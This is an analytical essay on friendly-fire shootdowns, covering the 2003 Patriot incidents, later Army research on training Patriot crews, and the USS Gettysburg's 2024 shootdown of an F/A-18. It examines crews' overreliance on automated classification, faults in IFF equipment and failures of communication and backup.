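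The 18 percent is a share of the occasions on which a Patriot unit fired, not of the friendly aircraft that Patriot units saw. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or individual flights, and the Defense Science Board counted some 60 Patriot batteries in the region. If every battery had seen every flight once, the batteries would have had about 2.46 million chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy.

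| Denominator | Number | Mistaken shootdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot engagements | 11 | 18 percent |
| Coalition sorties | about 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Possible sightings of a sortie by a battery | up to about 2.46 million | about 1 in 1.2 million |

The last row is only a rough guide, because many batteries were too far away to detect a given flight and some detected the same aircraft many times. The engagement rate is also based on very few cases, and would have been one in ten if Echo had not fired.

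None of these rates measures how well the crews checked the computer's classifications. Suppose the computer had labeled one friendly sortie in a thousand as a missile. Crews would have seen 41 false missile symbols alongside the nine real ones, so 82 percent of missile symbols would have been wrong. If crews had caught 39 of the 41 errors, they would still have shot down two aircraft, and the rate per engagement would still have been 18 percent.

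The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but the example shows why a Patriot crew needed to be suspicious of a missile symbol even if the computer was usually right about aircraft. Riggs wrote that Patriot screens displayed hundreds of false missiles during the war. Judging the crews would require knowing how many of these looked convincing and how often someone decided not to fire, because a count of engagements leaves out decisions to wait, such as Alpha's and, the next day, Echo's.

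### A van compared with a warship

The Vincennes crew decided for themselves that the airliner was an F-14. In the Patriot shootdowns, the computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile or a ballistic missile, and the crew had to find a reason to reject that classification. The Vincennes crew had about seven minutes from the airliner's takeoff, while the Patriot crew in Kuwait had one.

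A two-person crew in a quiet van has some advantages over the crew of a crowded CIC. The two sit side by side, so they don't have to compete for an opening on a voice net, and there is no large crew for a rumor to spread through. But they share one radar and computer, so even an assertive assistant who knows the officer's job perfectly may have no independent information to offer.

The most useful disagreement therefore has to come from outside the Patriot battery. In 1988, the crew of the frigate Sides could see that the airliner was climbing. The battery in Kuwait lacked a good connection to anyone who might have recognized the Tornado. Echo had a connection, but its battalion and another battery agreed with it. When a small crew is reassured mostly by units with the same equipment, adding more of those units to the network may make the crew more confident without making it more accurate.

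### Software, transponders and air routes

Crew communication may well have mattered less than the machines. Before the crew in Kuwait had anything to discuss, the Tornado's IFF had failed and the Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile. The board of inquiry found that a Mode IV reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. On communication, it said only that a better picture would have made a correct identification more likely.

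Most of the eight contributory factors the board listed concerned equipment, rules or airspace. For example, the Tornado had followed the published speeds and heights for returning to base, but the planners had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries. There was a procedure for an aircraft whose IFF had failed, but the airmen could use it only if they knew it had failed. Caplin (2004), a British defense minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame."

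The Defense Science Board also put Mode IV first among its concerns. Mode IV had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises before the war, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The board criticized Patriot's largely automatic operation as well. The system's designers had expected heavy missile attacks, but the crews in Iraq faced nine ballistic missiles, with many friendly aircraft in the sky.

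This argument is convincing for the Tornado. A better-trained crew might have waited, but within a minute it would have had to distrust its computer, go against its training and risk its own radar. If the aircraft's transponder had worked, the crew would not have needed to do any of this.

The case is weaker for White's F/A-18. A technical fault made a false missile appear on the screen, but the launchers were on standby so that people could catch such a fault. If Hawley is right, this safeguard failed because the battalion and the battery understood the same order differently. Better software would have prevented the mistake, but so would a brief explanation from someone who knew both what the director wanted and what the computer would do.

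Some of the technical failures were also failures to share information. A Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missiles before the invasion, and an internal Army report quoted by Riggs concluded that sharing this information could have minimized the problem. Douglas (2003), in *Operation Iraqi Freedom*, an Army information paper, found that units in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan did not tell one another about anomalies. Pilots weren't told either, according to White's father. After hearing about the Tornado, White wrote to his mother about "steering clear of the Patriot batteries", but he could not have known that Patriot crews had for weeks been seeing aircraft like his as missiles.

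The commander who reviewed the British inquiry wanted a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. He also wanted every aircraft to check its IFF with a controller after takeoff, which would have revealed the Tornado's fault before the aircraft reached Iraq. After the shootdowns, the U.S. Army improved its classification software and linked battalion control centers by satellite radio to the headquarters that identified targets and authorized engagements.

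The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, acted faster. After the second shootdown, it barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Crews now needed approval from outside the Patriot network, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask. No more Iraqi missiles came, so it is unknown whether permission would have arrived in time.

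## 2004 to 2017: what it took to train a Patriot crew

Requiring Patriot crews to ask permission before firing did not make them better at recognizing a false missile. In the spring of 2004, Major General Michael Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory to find out why the crews had believed their screens. Vane commanded Fort Bliss in Texas, then the home of Army air defense, and worried about what he called the crews' "absolute trust in automation".

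Hawley led a team that spent the summer and fall reading documents, interviewing people and watching crews train. In October the team told Vane that soldiers needed real control over engagements and that the Army should reconsider how much expertise the job demanded. An Army board of inquiry had reached a similar view. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) quotes the board's criticism of "rote drills" and its judgment that Patriot was too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

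The shootdowns had not surprised Hawley, who had written a paper in 1992 about the dangers of relying on automation in air defense. By his account, the Army reduced its crews' experience and training after the 1991 Gulf War.

### Drills and judgment

A drill teaches soldiers to carry out the same steps in the same order. Drills work well for learning to pack up a Patriot battery and set it up elsewhere, because the steps rarely change, but they work poorly for learning to judge an ambiguous track, because what the crew should check next depends on what it has just found. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, warn that a trainee could pass every separate task and still be "clueless" about fighting an air battle.

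Suppose the computer labels a track as a ballistic missile, but the track is moving at the speed of an aircraft. A crew could select the track, open its data, report it to the battalion and ready a launcher, all correctly and on time, without either soldier noticing the contradiction. In a crew that has learned to judge tracks together, the assistant might read the speed aloud and say it is too slow for a missile. The officer would then tell the battalion that he doubts the label.

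Hawley and Mares use "routine expertise" to mean doing the standard job well and "adaptive expertise" to mean recognizing when the standard job no longer fits the situation. They thought crews needed a solid grounding in routine work before they could learn to handle surprises.

Hawley and Mares thought that adding the 2003 shootdowns to the training scenarios would not be enough, because soldiers might assume that the computer could go wrong only in those ways. They also believed that a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same soldiers, who recognize it and start to "game" it.

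But a crew that doubts every missile symbol may let a real missile through. Hawley and colleagues wanted the Army to find out where the computer was unreliable and teach crews to be suspicious in those situations. They admitted that even well-prepared soldiers might not manage this.

Two skilled people don't automatically make a skilled crew. Hawley and Mares suggested adapting crew resource management, a form of aviation training that teaches crews to communicate, share tasks and use all available information. It has much in common with the Navy's team training.

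### How long it takes to qualify

The Army certified Patriot soldiers and crews at a series of levels called gunnery tables. In one battalion that Hawley and Mares describe, a new soldier had 90 days to pass the basic tables, 180 days to reach Table VIII as part of a crew, and 270 days to finish the advanced tables. Table VIII was the entry standard for crews, and people in the air-defense community told the researchers it amounted to a learner's permit.

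Hawley and colleagues compared American preparation times with those for two similar jobs.

| Job | Time to full qualification |
|---|---|
| U.S. Patriot tactical control officer | about 8 months |
| U.S. Patriot tactical control assistant | about 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot tactical control officer | at least 31 months |
| U.S. en route air traffic controller | 28–40 months |

The American Patriot figures are estimates from conversations with experts and assume the shortest period of on-the-job training. More than half of the assistant's 19-week course dealt with maintenance, which left under ten weeks for air battles. Israel put three officers in the van during alerts. New Israeli officers spent a year in a unit before joining a crew that answered real alerts, and anyone who later failed a periodic exam lost alert status.

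The researchers also cited a rule of thumb that it takes 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert at a complex job. At that pace, a soldier who did nothing but train for 270 days would get about 1,850 hours of practice. Four months of school, also spent only on training, would bring the total to about 2,700 hours, a little over half of the 5,000.

None of this proves that longer training would have prevented the shootdowns. Hawley and colleagues give no error rates for Israeli crews, and Israel chose its officer candidates from its best sergeants, who might have done well with any training. The researchers did not claim that 31 months was the right length for training.

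### Crews that did not stay together

Even a long course can't teach a soldier how a particular partner works. Over several months, an officer may learn that his assistant stops reporting when busy, and the assistant may learn which figures the officer forgets to check. If either one leaves, the other has to learn a new partner's habits. Hawley wrote in 2017 that Patriot soldiers still did not stay in hands-on air-battle jobs long enough to become proficient, and he blamed routine Army personnel practices.

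The Army also gave its air defenders other jobs. In the Army bulletin Fires (2009), Major General Howard Bromberg, who headed the air-defense branch, praised them for patrolling with the infantry, working with military police and supporting convoys. One air-defense battalion, minus some of its units, was on a 15-month mission handling detainees. Those soldiers probably had little chance to practice judging tracks together.

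Training Patriot crews in coordination may work as well as keeping the same people together. Hawley and Mares cite Army research that found this to be true of aircrews.

### The train-up of 2005 and 2006

The Army had developed new Patriot software, Post-Deployment Build 6, to fix many of the problems that had appeared in Iraq, and one unit had to learn it before a trial called a Limited User Test. From the fall of 2005 through the summer of 2006, the unit took a course on the new equipment and then did its own group training. Laboratory staff observed because they were going to evaluate the human side of the test, and this gave them a chance to see whether training had improved.

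The unit completed its training events, but individuals and crews did not meet their performance objectives. Hawley and Mares wrote that this "sounded an alarm bell loudly" for the observers.

The observers' account of the train-up describes no comparison group and gives no scores, so readers can't tell how many crews fell short, by how much, or whether they struggled with the software or with each other. The observers had also been criticizing Patriot training since 2004, so they may have been quick to see what they expected.

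Hawley and Mares blamed problems that the team had already described and that neither the course nor the unit had dealt with properly. In the 2006 report, Hawley and colleagues had criticized exercises without close supervision, too little emphasis on debriefing, and courses that ended on a fixed date whether or not soldiers had mastered the work. Under such a system, a unit can complete every scheduled event and still have unready crews. Hawley and Mares do not say which problem harmed the train-up most.

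### Junior soldiers at the console

Researchers at a different Army organization, the U.S. Army Research Institute, later reached similar conclusions after the commandant of the Air Defense School asked for a better way to work out what crews needed to learn. In *An Alternative Front End Analysis Strategy for Complex Systems*, Cobb, Brent and colleagues (2014) reviewed earlier research and identified three recurring problems: weak expertise, fading skills, and poor communication and coordination within crews.

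The Army usually broke a job into individual tasks and paid little attention to the points where people had to coordinate. In March 2014, Cobb and colleagues presented a plan that added an analysis of teamwork, and the school approved it for the next phase of their research. Cobb's group relied partly on Hawley's work, so their agreement with him is not fully independent.

For *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (2017), Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings interviewed 25 trainers and leaders at the school and 30 from operational units, and observed certification exercises for two battalions about to deploy.

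They describe a crew of three, in which a communications operator joins the tactical control officer and the assistant. The operator is not technically an air defender, but he handles reports, keeps a log and sometimes reminds the others of tasks. He may therefore be able to back them up, even if he can't judge the track himself.

The assistant is normally a sergeant, but Graves and colleagues saw lower-ranking specialists in the job and, in one case, a private. Lieutenants led all the crews they saw, although more experienced warrant officers could also fill the position. Both people judging a track could therefore be fairly new to the work. Their trainers often taught as an extra duty, and many had little preparation for teaching.

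In the certification exercises, crews fought three or four simulated battles a day, each lasting 20 to 45 minutes and followed by a debriefing. The simulation operators could add surprises at short notice, but a situation that required a real decision, beyond setting priorities, came up only once or twice a day. Crews that did badly repeated the same scenario or a close variation, and they tended to reuse the same steps instead of looking for a new solution.

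The more effective crews did show signs of a shared mental model, anticipating each other's actions and needs for information.

Graves and colleagues also saw a case for tight procedures. An inexperienced officer who improvises can cause a disaster, and a missile carrying a weapon of mass destruction could do far more harm than a mistaken shootdown.

### The Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer

Graves and colleagues built a desktop computer program to give new tactical control officers and assistants more practice making decisions. They asked 26 experts which situations required hard thinking and identified nine, including a misclassified track, a mass attack in which several aircraft emerge from a single track, and an equipment fault that leaves the battery only partly able to fight.

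The five modules are set in a fictional war in the southeastern United States, so the program needs no classified information. The user sees still images of a radar screen and a page of facts about the mission, the enemy, the terrain, the unit's equipment and the time available. The user then makes a decision or ranks three possible responses, and identifies the facts that mattered most. An expert explains each of the three decisions in the first module. In the advanced modules, the user makes several decisions before getting direct feedback. Poor choices lead toward a catastrophe, which the user can go back and avoid.

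A panel of four experts agreed on the preferred answers. The program scores users by adding up the squared differences between their answers and the panel's. For example, if the panel ranks three actions 1, 2 and 3 and the user ranks them 2, 1 and 3, the differences are 1, 1 and 0, for a total of 2. Reversing the panel's order gives 4 + 0 + 4, or 8.

The experts' preferred answers were not necessarily right, as with the Navy's scoring plan of 1991. Graves and colleagues found that Patriot experts rarely agreed on every aspect of a problem, and one of the four panel members had only recently graduated from the warrant officers' basic course.

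The researchers tried the program with tactical control assistants and warrant officers at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, who rated their own understanding and skills before and after the training. The ratings rose in all 11 areas, and the increase was statistically significant in six. That is probably too many to be due to chance, even though the same people gave all the ratings. But self-ratings can't show whether the soldiers would judge a track more accurately in a real van.

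The program trained individuals rather than crews. It put all the relevant facts on one page, so the user never had to ask a teammate for an aircraft's speed, notice that someone was overloaded, or persuade an officer to wait. Crew members could get some team practice by working through a module separately and then comparing their reasons, but the program scored each person alone.

### What had changed by 2017

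Hawley credited the Army with several changes. He thought the most important was that it now accepted that Patriot could be wrong. Trainees practiced situations like those of 2003 and learned how to question the computer's classification. Decisions to fire received more oversight, and the Air Force still held the authority to approve them.

Hawley thought the training itself had changed much less. Courses were not substantially longer, most of the new material had been added to old courses, and the Army had not adopted the new approaches that researchers recommended. Incidents like those of 2003 still happened during tests of new software, especially when soldiers faced something they had not practiced. Hawley does not say how often these incidents happened, but one would expect them from crews with routine but not adaptive expertise.

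He was judging the Army partly by whether it had followed his advice, but Graves and colleagues also found that Patriot training still consisted mostly of procedures. The Air Defense School's commandant requested the 2014 study, and its leaders heard the results of the cognitive trainer project in October 2016. This suggests that the school took the criticism seriously, although commissioning research is easier than changing how the Army assigns people.

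Crews could decide less on their own because they needed outside approval. Graves and colleagues noted that restrictive rules turned some decisions into fixed procedures or requests for permission. The crew's judgment still matters, because the person giving permission may depend on the crew to report that a track looks wrong.

After working with Patriot for more than 35 years, Hawley was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for people supervising a nearly autonomous weapon. He argued that the system is fully automatic in practice if its crew lacks the knowledge to overrule the computer.

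The Army was also planning to connect Patriot with other air-defense systems through its Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense program. Hawley and Mares had expected this to make the crews' work even more demanding, and Cobb and colleagues proposed adding teamwork to the Army's analysis with the program in mind. A crew connected to different kinds of radar might get the independent check that was missing in 2003, if its members knew which reports were independent and had time to ask.

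## 2024 to 2026: the Gettysburg shootdown and the failure of backup

The cruiser USS Gettysburg had many of the outside connections that the Patriot crew in Kuwait lacked. In December 2024 it was in the Red Sea with the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman and could compare its radar picture with those of the carrier and a radar aircraft overhead. Even so, early on 22 December its crew mistook two of the Truman's F/A-18s for cruise missiles and fired at both. The two aviators in the first jet ejected just before the missile hit it, and the second missile narrowly missed the other jet.

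Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh oversaw the Navy's 152-page investigation, according to Marine Corps Times. The Navy released it a year later, heavily redacted, along with a summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025). The summary lists three contributing factors: too little joint training between the Gettysburg and its strike group (the carrier, its aircraft and its escorts), a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", and a lack of cohesion across the group. All three concern people, but the investigators also found a good deal of faulty equipment.

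### The night of 21–22 December

Published accounts give different times for the shootdown. Marine Corps Times puts both launches at 23:25 to 23:26 Zulu (Greenwich time) on 21 December. Yemen is three hours ahead, so it was 02:25 there on 22 December. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives shortly before 2 a.m. local time, which would fit better if the ships' clocks were two hours ahead of Greenwich. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gives about 3 a.m. in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an essay he wrote before the Navy released its findings.

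The table assumes that the evening times in Marine Corps Times are also Zulu.

| Event | Zulu time | Time in Yemen |
|---|---|---|
| The Truman launches its strike on the Houthis | about 17:00 | about 20:00 |
| The Link 16 data link fails | about 18:00 | about 21:00 |
| Link 16 returns | just after 21:00 | just after midnight |
| The Gettysburg fires at two F/A-18s | 23:25–23:26 | 02:25–02:26 |
| An officer on the admiral's staff first orders a halt | about 23:30 | about 02:30 |

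The strike group had come to fight the Houthis, a Yemeni movement that was attacking merchant ships. The Gettysburg directed air defense for the whole group, but TWZ reports that it did not take part in planning that evening's strike. The Truman's air wing prepared a briefing on air defense, but the group's air-defense commander had not fully approved it and some of the units involved never received it.

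The Houthis struck back sooner than the crew expected. A U.S. official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* said the strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and had reports of more drones in the air. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded the Gettysburg, told investigators that the reassignment surprised him and that he called his superiors to voice concern.

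A new watch took over in the Gettysburg's combat information center (CIC) while the jets were returning to the carrier, according to The Washington Times (2025). At about the same time, the cruiser had to reduce its radar coverage to land its helicopter. Some messages about the returning aircraft went unacknowledged, and watchstanders on the Gettysburg came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed. They therefore had little reason to think that an unidentified contact flying toward the carrier was friendly.

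The crew first labeled the two jets "unknown" and then took them for cruise missiles. The first F/A-18 was a tanker that had just refueled the second. The tanker's aviators saw the launch and assumed the missile was aimed at a drone, until it turned toward them. About a minute later the Gettysburg fired at the second jet. The pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet.

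The Associated Press's *Takeaways from the Navy's investigations into 4 mishaps during Houthi campaign* says the ship stopped the second missile shortly before impact. If so, someone in the CIC recognized the mistake within seconds. But the aviators described a missile that burned out, missed them and fell into the sea, and the Navy called it a "near miss" in its summary.

The Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire. Marine Corps Times and Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* both mention this without explaining why the ship held fire. If a watchstander objected, that would be the best example of backup that night. But the crew may have held fire only because the alarm had already spread.

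### Failures in IFF, Link 16 and radar coverage

The Gettysburg's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment had been failing intermittently for weeks. Watchstanders told investigators that it sometimes displayed old replies or omitted those in Mode V, the encrypted military mode that succeeded Mode IV. The ship also had trouble matching IFF replies with the Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft.

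Link 16 should have provided a separate check on the jets' identity. Aircraft use it to broadcast their own position and identity, so a friendly jet can appear on a ship's display even if its IFF reply is missing. But the investigators found that its performance on the Gettysburg had "noticeably degraded", with repeated outages in the days and hours before the shootdown. A long outage that evening had ended more than two hours before the crew fired, so it does not by itself explain why nobody recognized the jets as friendly.

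Eyer's essay for Station HYPO offers a possible reason. According to his unnamed sources, three faults in the ship's central Aegis software were delaying Mode V replies, aircraft's reports of their own positions, and reports from electronic-warfare operators. He also heard that the jet was not transmitting on Link 16. The investigators confirmed problems with the IFF and with the Link 16 position reports, but the passages quoted in the press do not describe these software faults.

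If Eyer's sources were right about the software, the crew could easily have misjudged the evidence. A contact with no IFF reply and no Link 16 report would have seemed to fail two independent tests. But if the same faulty program had held up both messages, the second gap added little to the first, and both were better evidence of a fault in the ship's computer than of the aircraft's identity.

The radar picture was also incomplete. The Gettysburg had restored full coverage only shortly before it fired, and the E-2D Hawkeye, the radar aircraft overhead, was having trouble with its radar. Eyer's sources said that one operator had received a valid Mode V reply from the jet before the helicopter landed. When the radar detected the jet again, the crew identified it as a missile. If the sources were right, the ship lost the correct identification when it lost the track, unless the operator remembered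 the earlier contact and realized that this was the same aircraft.

### What the new watch was not told

The watchstanders on duty did not know that the IFF was malfunctioning. According to Marine Corps Times, the investigators cited "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working properly. Other people on the ship had seen the IFF fail many times, so the watchstanders' ignorance of the problem was a failure of communication.

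An operator can't easily discover such a fault from his screen, because a friendly aircraft whose reply goes missing looks the same as a missile, which never replies. Someone usually has to tell him about the fault beforehand, and the obvious time to do so is at a change of watch.

Suppose that working IFF equipment displays replies from 98 of every 100 friendly aircraft, and that a contact is equally likely to be a friendly jet or a missile. If no reply appears, the chance that the contact is friendly is 2 in 102, or about 2 percent. If the equipment misses half of all friendly replies, that chance rises to 50 in 150, or about 33 percent. These figures are invented, but they show how much one sentence about the equipment from the previous watch could have changed what a missing reply meant.

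According to TWZ, nobody properly reported the equipment failures up the chain of command. Eyer's sources said that the crew knew the Cooperative Engagement Capability was not working but did not report it, and that the Navy's engineers had delivered the software without telling the crew about its faults. The crew could therefore have known that replies kept disappearing without knowing why or realizing that the same program might be holding up other messages.

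Eyer also writes that the missile system automatically queries an aircraft before every launch and won't fire if it gets a valid Mode V reply. This is a good safeguard when IFF works, but if IFF fails, a captain who expects the system to stop him from shooting at a friendly aircraft may be less cautious.

### Who said the jets were friendly

Not everyone shared the mistake made aboard the Gettysburg. In a passage quoted by Task & Purpose, the investigators wrote that watchstanders across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". They concluded that the watchstanders had failed to use "formal forceful backup", although the Navy had trained and certified them in it.

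According to Eyer's essay, an electronic-warfare operator on the Gettysburg recognized the jet from its radar emissions, but apparently reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking. The report then got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier said over the air-defense radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but Eyer judged that she was neither persistent nor forceful enough to get through the noise.

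Eyer relied on unnamed sources, and the public reporting on the Navy's investigation does not confirm these two incidents, but they fit the investigators' general finding that people had the information and did not press it on the decision-makers. If the incidents happened as Eyer describes, they call for different remedies. The operator needed closed-loop communication, so that he would know his report had not arrived. The woman on the carrier needed to repeat herself, or someone on the Gettysburg needed to answer her.

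Putting all the responsibility on the speaker is a little unfair. The tactical information coordinator on the Vincennes was very persistent but wrong about the altitude, so a captain can't simply believe whoever repeats a claim most often. A report such as "your target is friendly, I hold its Mode V reply" gives him a reason to wait that "it's friendly" does not.

### Five minutes before an order to stop

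The first sign of trouble on the carrier came at 23:25, when the strike group's lawyer noticed blue tracks, which mark friendly forces, on what people had taken for a cruise missile. Then someone said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." According to Marine Corps Times, the battle watch captain, the officer who monitored the fighting for the admiral, took almost five minutes to order the Gettysburg to hold or cease fire.

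TWZ reports that people on the Gettysburg ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. This fits with the battle watch captain's delay if others made the early calls. Business Insider reports that the aviators in the second jet made several mayday calls. Eyer wondered whether the first jet had already switched to the carrier's landing frequency. If either jet had, the cruiser's watchstanders may not have been listening to it.

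If nobody heard the calls, the Navy should look at its circuits and its procedures for repeating messages. If people heard them and carried on, it should ask whether they doubted the speaker, misunderstood which ship or aircraft the message concerned, or were waiting for someone senior to confirm it. "Stop shooting at us" was an understandable thing to say, but it didn't name the ship that was firing or the aircraft in danger.

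The investigators found that the strike group's admiral should have prevented the second shot. Under command by negation, he was supposed to overrule a subordinate's dangerous decision, and his silence let the Gettysburg continue. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, told Task & Purpose that superior officers are obliged to step in.

The Gettysburg fired its two missiles about a minute apart, which left little time to stop the second launch. The lawyer could have alerted the battle watch captain, who could have ordered a cease-fire by radio. A watchstander on the cruiser would then have told Hodges, and Hodges would have told his crew to stop. At ten seconds per message, this would have taken 40 seconds and left 20 for everyone to understand what had happened. A well-practiced staff might have managed it, but the better opportunity came before the first launch,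 when people on the carrier could have told the Gettysburg which aircraft were still in the air.

The delay is harder to excuse after the second shot. By then the Gettysburg had fired twice in about a minute and was targeting a third aircraft, yet the battle watch captain took several more minutes to give an order.

### Seven days out of 45

The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. It entered the Red Sea on 18 December, three days before the strike. If those three days are among the seven, the ship had spent four of the previous 42 days with the group.

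Marine Corps Times reports that the Gettysburg and the Truman spent nearly 60 percent of their time at sea apart during their joint deployment. They were apart for a much larger share of the weeks just before they had to fight as a group.

Those weeks matter because each ship's crew needed an up-to-date shared mental model of the other's work. The cruiser's air-defense crew had to know how the Truman's jets usually returned, which circuits they used and who would announce that the last one had landed. The carrier's staff had to know that the cruiser could not rely on its IFF. Ships that have barely worked together can exchange track numbers over a data link, but their crews can't learn each other's assumptions that way.

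Training before the deployment had not made up for this. One strike group official complained to investigators that a group exercise lasted only two days and that people moved from one item to the next. "We never really got a chance to learn from the integration," the official said. If a crew discovers during an exercise that nobody is monitoring the circuit on which the carrier announces recoveries, it can fix the problem only if it has time to discuss it and try again.

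Time together doesn't guarantee good communication, and the investigators could not test whether a crew that had spent all 45 days with the carrier would have done better. The carrier's absence did not cause the new watch's ignorance of the IFF fault, since the people who knew about it were on the same ship. The separation better explains why the Gettysburg's crew lost track of which jets had landed and why they gave so little weight to calls from the carrier.

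### The captain who had lost the picture

The investigators wrote that Hodges had "low situational awareness" and that his CIC team was "unable to help him regain it". Situational awareness means knowing what is nearby, what it is doing and what it will probably do next. A captain gets most of this information from other people, so if he misunderstands the situation, someone has to notice and correct him.

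That is difficult if the team shares the captain's mistaken beliefs. A watchstander who also believes that all the jets have landed and that IFF is working has no reason to object when the captain treats a contact as a missile. Some of Hodges's crew may therefore have been unable to help. The electronic-warfare operator in Eyer's account and the people on the carrier who knew the jet was friendly could have helped if they had known what Hodges believed.

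A captain can expose a mistaken belief of his own by saying what he thinks and why: "I believe all our aircraft are aboard. This contact has no IFF reply." Anyone who knew about the IFF fault or the two jets waiting to land would then have a specific statement to correct. But the Navy's training trials suggested that a leader's summary can make people less willing to disagree, so he would also need to ask for contrary evidence and wait for an answer.

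The investigators also cited physical and psychological factors, and Business Insider reports that fatigue may have played a role. A crew that had just fought off real missiles and drones in the middle of the night could easily mistake an aircraft for another missile, much as the Vincennes crew mistook one for an attacker, but fatigue does not explain why nobody passed on the IFF fault.

### How much blame the captain deserves

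The investigators judged Hodges's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) and several other outlets. (TWZ quotes "responsible" instead of "reasonable".) The investigators added that "action at multiple levels" could have prevented it. Breaking Defense concluded that they blamed the captain most, while the Associated Press emphasized that CIC sailors were poorly trained and relied too much on technology.

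The investigators judged the captain's decision against the "totality of information available" to him, which makes it look worse than it may have looked to him. Information on one operator's console, or stuck in a computer, is available to the ship but not necessarily to the captain. If the crew had the evidence and didn't pass it on, the investigators were partly judging the captain on the crew's communication.

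They answered that Hodges could have understood and reduced both the equipment problems and the weaknesses of his watchstanders before that night. A captain who knows that IFF keeps failing can require a second form of identification before every shot and make sure that each new watch hears about the fault. Hodges was near the end of a two-year tour, so he'd had time to set such rules. The argument is persuasive for the faults his crew had noticed, but much weaker for software defects that, if Eyer is right, nobody had disclosed to the ship.

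A senior Navy officer told TWZ that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" but affected ships "across the board". More than 30 of the Navy's surface warships had taken part in the fighting. One shootdown is too little evidence to tell whether the Gettysburg's crew was worse than crews whose ships had the same fault, or just unlucky. Only the Gettysburg shot down an American jet, but other ships may never have faced that fault along with reduced radar coverage, a change of watch and jets returning during an attack.

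Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who endorsed the investigation, took some of the blame, writing that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the strike group's equipment and its proficiency. He wrote that an accurate assessment would have encouraged "a questioning attitude and more effective backup". The admission is useful because a captain can't decide how long his ship trains with a carrier or when the Navy sends it to war.

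Eyer went further, writing that the Gettysburg had done badly in pre-deployment training and that the Navy certified the ship anyway because it had too few cruisers to send another. The investigators did find the watchstanders' proficiency deficient. They also said the Navy had certified the watchstanders in the backup they failed to provide, so certification was evidently a poor predictor of how they would perform in combat.

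Hodges gave up command on 30 January 2025. Some accounts say he "was relieved", a phrase the Navy uses for both routine handovers and dismissals. According to *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025), officials said the change was on schedule. The Navy later said it had taken "accountability actions" but redacted the names and any punishments, so outsiders can't tell whether it held the admiral's staff to the same standard as the captain.

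### Software repairs and 15 training initiatives

By December 2025, the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting faults in the Aegis system, an official told TWZ. Another official said the Navy had started 15 training initiatives, led by its development center for surface and mine warfare. Hakimzadeh recommended sharing the investigation with dozens of units and commands, and a new Office of Warfighting Advantage was to make sure future training included lessons from such accidents.

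Those repairs should help even if crews communicate no better than before. If IFF replies appear when they should, a tired operator doesn't have to remember that they might be missing. But crews will encounter other faults and will still need to tell each other about them. Asked about the Navy's mishaps, a senior official told Breaking Defense he could not say "with full confidence" that the Navy had addressed everything that could go wrong.

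Some of the aviators thought the Navy was slow to learn. Their accounts of the shootdown reached social media before the investigation was public, and investigators found that the aircrew was upset that nobody seemed to be fixing the problem or taking responsibility. The two crews could have started a debriefing before the software repairs began. They could have discussed, for example, when the Gettysburg's crew thought the last jet had landed and who on the Truman could have corrected them.

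Spending and the number of initiatives don't show whether a crew would do better. The Navy could test this in a simulator by making the IFF fail an hour before a change of watch, then having a friendly jet approach without an IFF reply. Observers could record whether the new watch knew about the fault, whether anyone said the jet was friendly, and how long the captain took to answer.
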